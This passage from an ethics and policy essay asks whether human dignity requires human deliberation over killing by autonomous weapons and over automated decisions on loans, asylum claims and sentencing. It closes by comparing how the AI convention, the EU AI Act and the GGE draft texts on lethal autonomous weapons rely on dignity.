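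The conclusion also applies to more weapons than its supporters usually mention. If a munition destroys a tank after matching it to a target profile, nobody has weighed the crew's lives either. Someone who accepts the premises would need another reason to ban weapons that target people directly, as the ICRC (2026) proposes, but allow those that target tanks.

### Missiles and frightened soldiers

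One objection is that other ways of killing show victims no more respect than autonomous weapons do. An artillery crew may fire at people 20 kilometres away whom it never sees. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement in a doorway without thinking about anybody's worth. If autonomous weapons do their victims a special wrong, it must be one that the victims of the artillery crew and the soldier do not suffer.

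Amanda Sharkey (2018), who supports a ban on autonomous weapons but doubts that dignity is the best argument for it, describes three possible positions on dignity. The first is that all killing in war violates it, the second is that any weapon does so if it causes extreme suffering or humiliation, and the third is that autonomous weapons do so in a way that others do not. Only the third gives a reason to treat autonomous weapons differently from other weapons.

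Some of the Kantian criticisms fail this test. Ulgen objects that the weapons expose their targets to danger while their users stay safe, but this is also true of a drone piloted from another continent. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, much as torture does, but he thinks remote-controlled missiles could do the same.

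A better reply distinguishes a person who fails in a duty from an arrangement in which nobody can fulfil it. The frightened soldier could have looked before he fired, and his army can train him to do so. If the drone selects its own targets out of radio contact, nobody can look. This distinguishes the drone from the soldier but not from the artillery crew, who could not consider the individuals they hit either. If anyone respected those people, it was the officer who ordered the barrage.

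Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for an objection to autonomous weapons that does not also apply to long-distance weapons guided by people. They propose that soldiers on both sides are parties to an implicit contract, under which each gives up the right not to be attacked by other human beings but keeps it against machines. The contract therefore covers an artillery crew but not an autonomous drone, which is the distinction critics of autonomous weapons need. However, it is hard to show that soldiers ever agreed to such terms, and a conscript might well say that he never gave anyone permission to kill him. The proposal also does not explain what is wrong with killing civilians by machine, since they are not parties to the contract.

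Landmines are probably a more useful comparison than missiles. A mine kills whoever steps on it, without anyone considering that person. Heyns says one reason states banned mines was the view that machines should not have power over life and death. A critic of autonomous weapons who also opposes anti-personnel mines is at least consistent, though most states that joined the ban were probably more concerned about children stepping on mines years after a war.

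### Does the commander's decision count?

The fourth premise is open to challenge because the commander has made a decision. She chose the valley, the hour and the kind of target, and she may have thought hard about the people who would die. Suppose she has watched 30 soldiers dig in on a ridge and sends the drone to attack them. She knows roughly who they are and why she wants to attack, so she has considered their lives about as fully as an artillery officer would. It seems wrong to say that nobody deliberated.

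Now suppose she sends the drone to search the valley for an hour and attack any armed soldier it finds. She has approved attacks on anyone who fits a description, without knowing who that will be. The drone may kill no one or 30 people, and some of them may not have been in the valley when she decided. The premise is much more plausible in this case.

The argument therefore depends on how specific the deliberation must be. If general deliberation about "enemy soldiers" is enough, an autonomous weapon with sensible limits meets the requirement. If someone must consider each individual, the argument also rules out most artillery. Asaro requires an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force", which suggests an intermediate position in which someone must decide on each particular attack, knowing roughly who is there. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons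 systems* observes that moral arguments of this kind support particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control. Limits on area and duration can keep the number of mistakes low, but they do not by themselves ensure that anyone considers the people who die.

On this reading the argument also applies to decision-support systems, as The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* also argues. Asaro writes that a poorly trained person who has to confirm targets from a list by pressing a button may be "no better than an automaton". It is doubtful that the intelligence officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name gave weight to anybody's life in that time. If deliberation is what matters, the same objection applies to him and to the drone.

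### What if the machine saves lives?

The argument is hardest to accept when more people would die if humans made the decisions. Suppose human crews would kill 20 civilians by mistake in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 8. If delegation is inherently wrong, Heyns's position implies that the army should still use human crews. The relatives of the 12 additional victims could fairly ask how that choice respects the victims' dignity.

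Asaro replies that if a machine recognises civilians more reliably than soldiers do, the army can have it warn the crew and let them decide. This would often work, keeping most of the benefit when the crew has time and generally takes good advice. But people with good advice frequently do worse than the machine alone, and a jammed drone can't send warnings. If the advised crews still killed 14 civilians, the army would have to choose between keeping human deliberation and saving 6 lives.

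It seems more reasonable to treat dignity as a weighty reason than as an absolute one. A human decision might be worth having if the machine is only slightly more accurate, but not if it would lead to hundreds more deaths. This view gives up Heyns's claim that no other consideration could justify the weapons. But unlike the argument from error, dignity is still a reason for a human decision when the machine is as accurate as a person.

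### Is dignity too unclear to carry the argument?

Sharkey thinks the main weakness of the dignity argument is that people do not agree on what dignity is. It can mean a worth that every human has and cannot lose, or a standing that humiliation can destroy. Both senses are needed to describe a concentration camp, where guards rob prisoners of dignity in the second sense but the prisoners keep their equal worth. Some writers treat dignity as a right and others as the basis of all human rights. Birnbacher complains that people use the word for anything immoral, or to express disgust.

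Her example of the practical problem is a promise by the president of KAIST, a South Korean university that researchers had threatened to boycott. He said the university would not conduct research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". It is unclear what else this excludes. The promise could rule out all military research, or only research that replaces human control with AI.

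*Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (Lim, 2019) adds that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what it needs to prove. Someone who doubts that a machine's decision wrongs the soldier will not be persuaded by being told that it violates his dignity.

One reply is that dignity has been clear enough for courts to apply. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects to save other people. But the order would have violated the passengers' dignity even if the minister had agonised over it. The judgment therefore shows that a human decision is not sufficient for respect, and it does not establish that one is necessary.

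A second reply is to avoid the word "dignity", as Heyns did in 2013. The numbered premises refer instead to giving weight to a life and understanding a death. Those ideas are also disputed, but a critic can identify which premise she rejects. This answers much of the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't explain why the missing deliberation wrongs the victim. Robert Sparrow, whose earlier argument concerned responsibility, concludes in *Robots and respect* that the foundations of this objection are weaker than critics of autonomous weapons have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to demand a prohibition.

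Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons are against human dignity, but finds this argument insufficient on its own. She would combine it with arguments about legal compliance, global security and technical competence, and she finds the argument from the technology's limits most convincing. This is sensible advice for a campaign, but it makes the case against these weapons depend heavily on what machines cannot do. Rosert and Sauer warn that such a case weakens if machines improve.

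### Loans, asylum claims and sentences

If people wrong a soldier by letting a machine decide to kill him, a bank might also wrong a loan applicant by letting a machine decide her application. Heyns's report mentions decisions that "subject people to other grave consequences" alongside killing, and gives court judgments as an example of decisions that require value judgements. It also notes that legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence. Asaro writes that similar arguments might apply to arrest, deportation, eviction and the denial of healthcare. He rejects automated justice, however well it performs, because due process includes the right to question a rule and to appeal to human understanding.

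The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined this idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found no general justification for such a right. He considered accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to act on individual reasons, and wider harms to society. A machine can sometimes do as well in these respects as an official, who may be inaccurate, refuse to listen or give a standard reason. Huq usually prefers an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would address problems such as discrimination and unfair procedure in the system itself.

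Huq's conclusion is persuasive if the value of a human decision lies in its results, but it will not fully convince someone who believes that the absence of a person is itself wrong. In 2023 the philosopher John Tasioulas argued that the debate about AI judges concentrates too much on whether their decisions would be correct. In his view, the process also matters, including whether the judge can answer for a decision and has a reciprocal relationship with the person it affects. He did not conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge.

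In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, the computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a narrower reason, which is that individual justice needs human judgement. He describes individual justice as deciding a case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases, and argues that a model necessarily treats each applicant as one of a group. Suppose 100 loan applicants have the same data and 20 of them will default. A model that refuses everyone with a predicted default rate above 15% refuses all 100, including the 80 who would repay. A loan officer might discover that one applicant missed her payments only while she was in hospital.

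The officer also generalises. He believes the hospital explanation matters because he knows that people usually recover and go back to work. But he can decide that a fact nobody planned for is relevant. If he is allowed to look only at the same data as the model, he provides no more individual justice than it does. He might also treat two similar applicants differently, so individual justice can conflict with consistency.

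There are three main positions on how far a right to a human decision should extend.

| Position | Refusing a loan | Scoring an asylum claim | Setting a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wherever someone judges a person | A person must decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| By degree of stake | Review on request may be enough | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Only for killing | No dignity objection | No dignity objection, unless removal would probably mean death | No dignity objection, except to a death sentence |

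The broadest position treats every judgement of a person alike, but this would give a student a right to have a person mark a multiple-choice test. It also assumes that people find a human decision more respectful. A woman who has just separated from her partner may well prefer an online form to explaining her private life to a stranger. If the right to a human decision exists to protect her dignity, it makes more sense to let her choose. An early draft of the AI convention included such an option.

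Irreversibility is a good argument for the narrowest position. The bank can reconsider the loan and a higher court can shorten the sentence, so the people affected can still be shown respect later, but nobody can reverse the soldier's death. However, a state that deports someone to a country where she faces torture may not be able to undo that either, and a court cannot give back two years that a prisoner should not have served. It would be strange if human deliberation had no value once the victim was likely to survive.

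The position based on stakes avoids both problems, but stakes alone do not explain enough. Hospitals may allocate kidneys with points for tissue match and waiting time. The result can decide whether a patient lives, yet the points do not obviously insult those who wait longer, because they do not measure anyone's character or honesty. In an asylum case, however, the official often has to decide whether the applicant is telling the truth about the worst events of her life. If the state refuses her because software scored her account at 0.3, no person has considered whether to believe her.

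A criminal sentence differs again because it expresses blame. When a judge tells an offender that what he did was wrong, the judge speaks for a community whose members can resent the crime and might forgive it. A program can calculate a three-year sentence from the guidelines, but it is hard to see who would be blaming the offender. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an offender's risk score at sentencing but not to let the score determine the sentence. A judge who follows this rule can use a better prediction and still decide what the offender deserves.

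The most defensible view is therefore that the case for a human decision grows with the stakes and with how much the decision depends on judging the person's honesty, character or blame. Asylum and sentencing decisions rank high on both. Most loan decisions rank low on both, so an accurate model is probably acceptable if a person is available to handle complaints. This view doesn't assume that a machine would be wrong more often, but it does require officials who really listen, because an asylum officer who copies the software's score into a letter shows the applicant very little respect.

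### How far the three instruments rely on dignity

The AI convention relies on dignity most openly. Article 7 requires each state to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy". The explanatory report adds that AI should not dehumanise people or reduce them to mere data points, which is close to the Kantian objection to treating someone as an object. This is a reason to have humans make decisions, but the convention imposes no duty to do so. Article 7 does not mention human decisions, and a state could argue that it respects a benefit claimant's dignity by telling her what the software did and letting her contest it. The negotiators' removal of the right to human review supports that reading.

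The AI Act's recitals link dignity to the bans on manipulation and on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Recital 58 also says that systems used to decide on essential benefits may infringe human dignity. The ban on predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime comes closest to individual justice, since Recital 42 says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour.

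Article 14 does not mention dignity, but the fundamental rights it protects include human dignity, which Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares inviolable. A court could therefore count harm to dignity among the risks that oversight must reduce. But if lawmakers had thought that a decision without human deliberation wrongs the person affected, they would presumably have required a person to decide each case. Corrêa and colleagues describe human involvement as a normative and political choice that societies might keep even if automated oversight became feasible everywhere. The Act clearly makes that choice for courts, where Recital 61 keeps the final decision human, but not for welfare offices or employers.

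The weapons drafts rely on dignity least, although the dignity argument began with weapons. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS does not mention dignity. Its nearest passage repeats the old rule that "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. Another calls for "due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command. The draft requires a human to assess the legal obligations, but it does not specify what the ethical considerations are or who should weigh them. A state could satisfy the ethics clause by having a committee approve the weapon years before its use.

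*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair of the expert group separated the legal and ethical obligations when he revised the draft in January 2026. The ethical considerations were still in paragraph 36 when the final session began, according to Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which urged states to keep them. Two days later, according to a United Nations transcript, Portugal told the group that the ethical and legal framework for military AI was lacking or not clear enough.

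It is uncertain whether the ethical clause survived into the 2026 elements text. The chair summarised the adopted text a week later, in a meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He presented control and human judgement as a means of complying with international law and did not mention ethics, though a short summary can omit a clause that is still in the text. Even if the clause remains, the stated purpose of human judgement is legal compliance. A government could therefore argue that a weapon which reliably complied with the law needed less human judgement, and the text would give the soldier with the ammunition no grounds to object.
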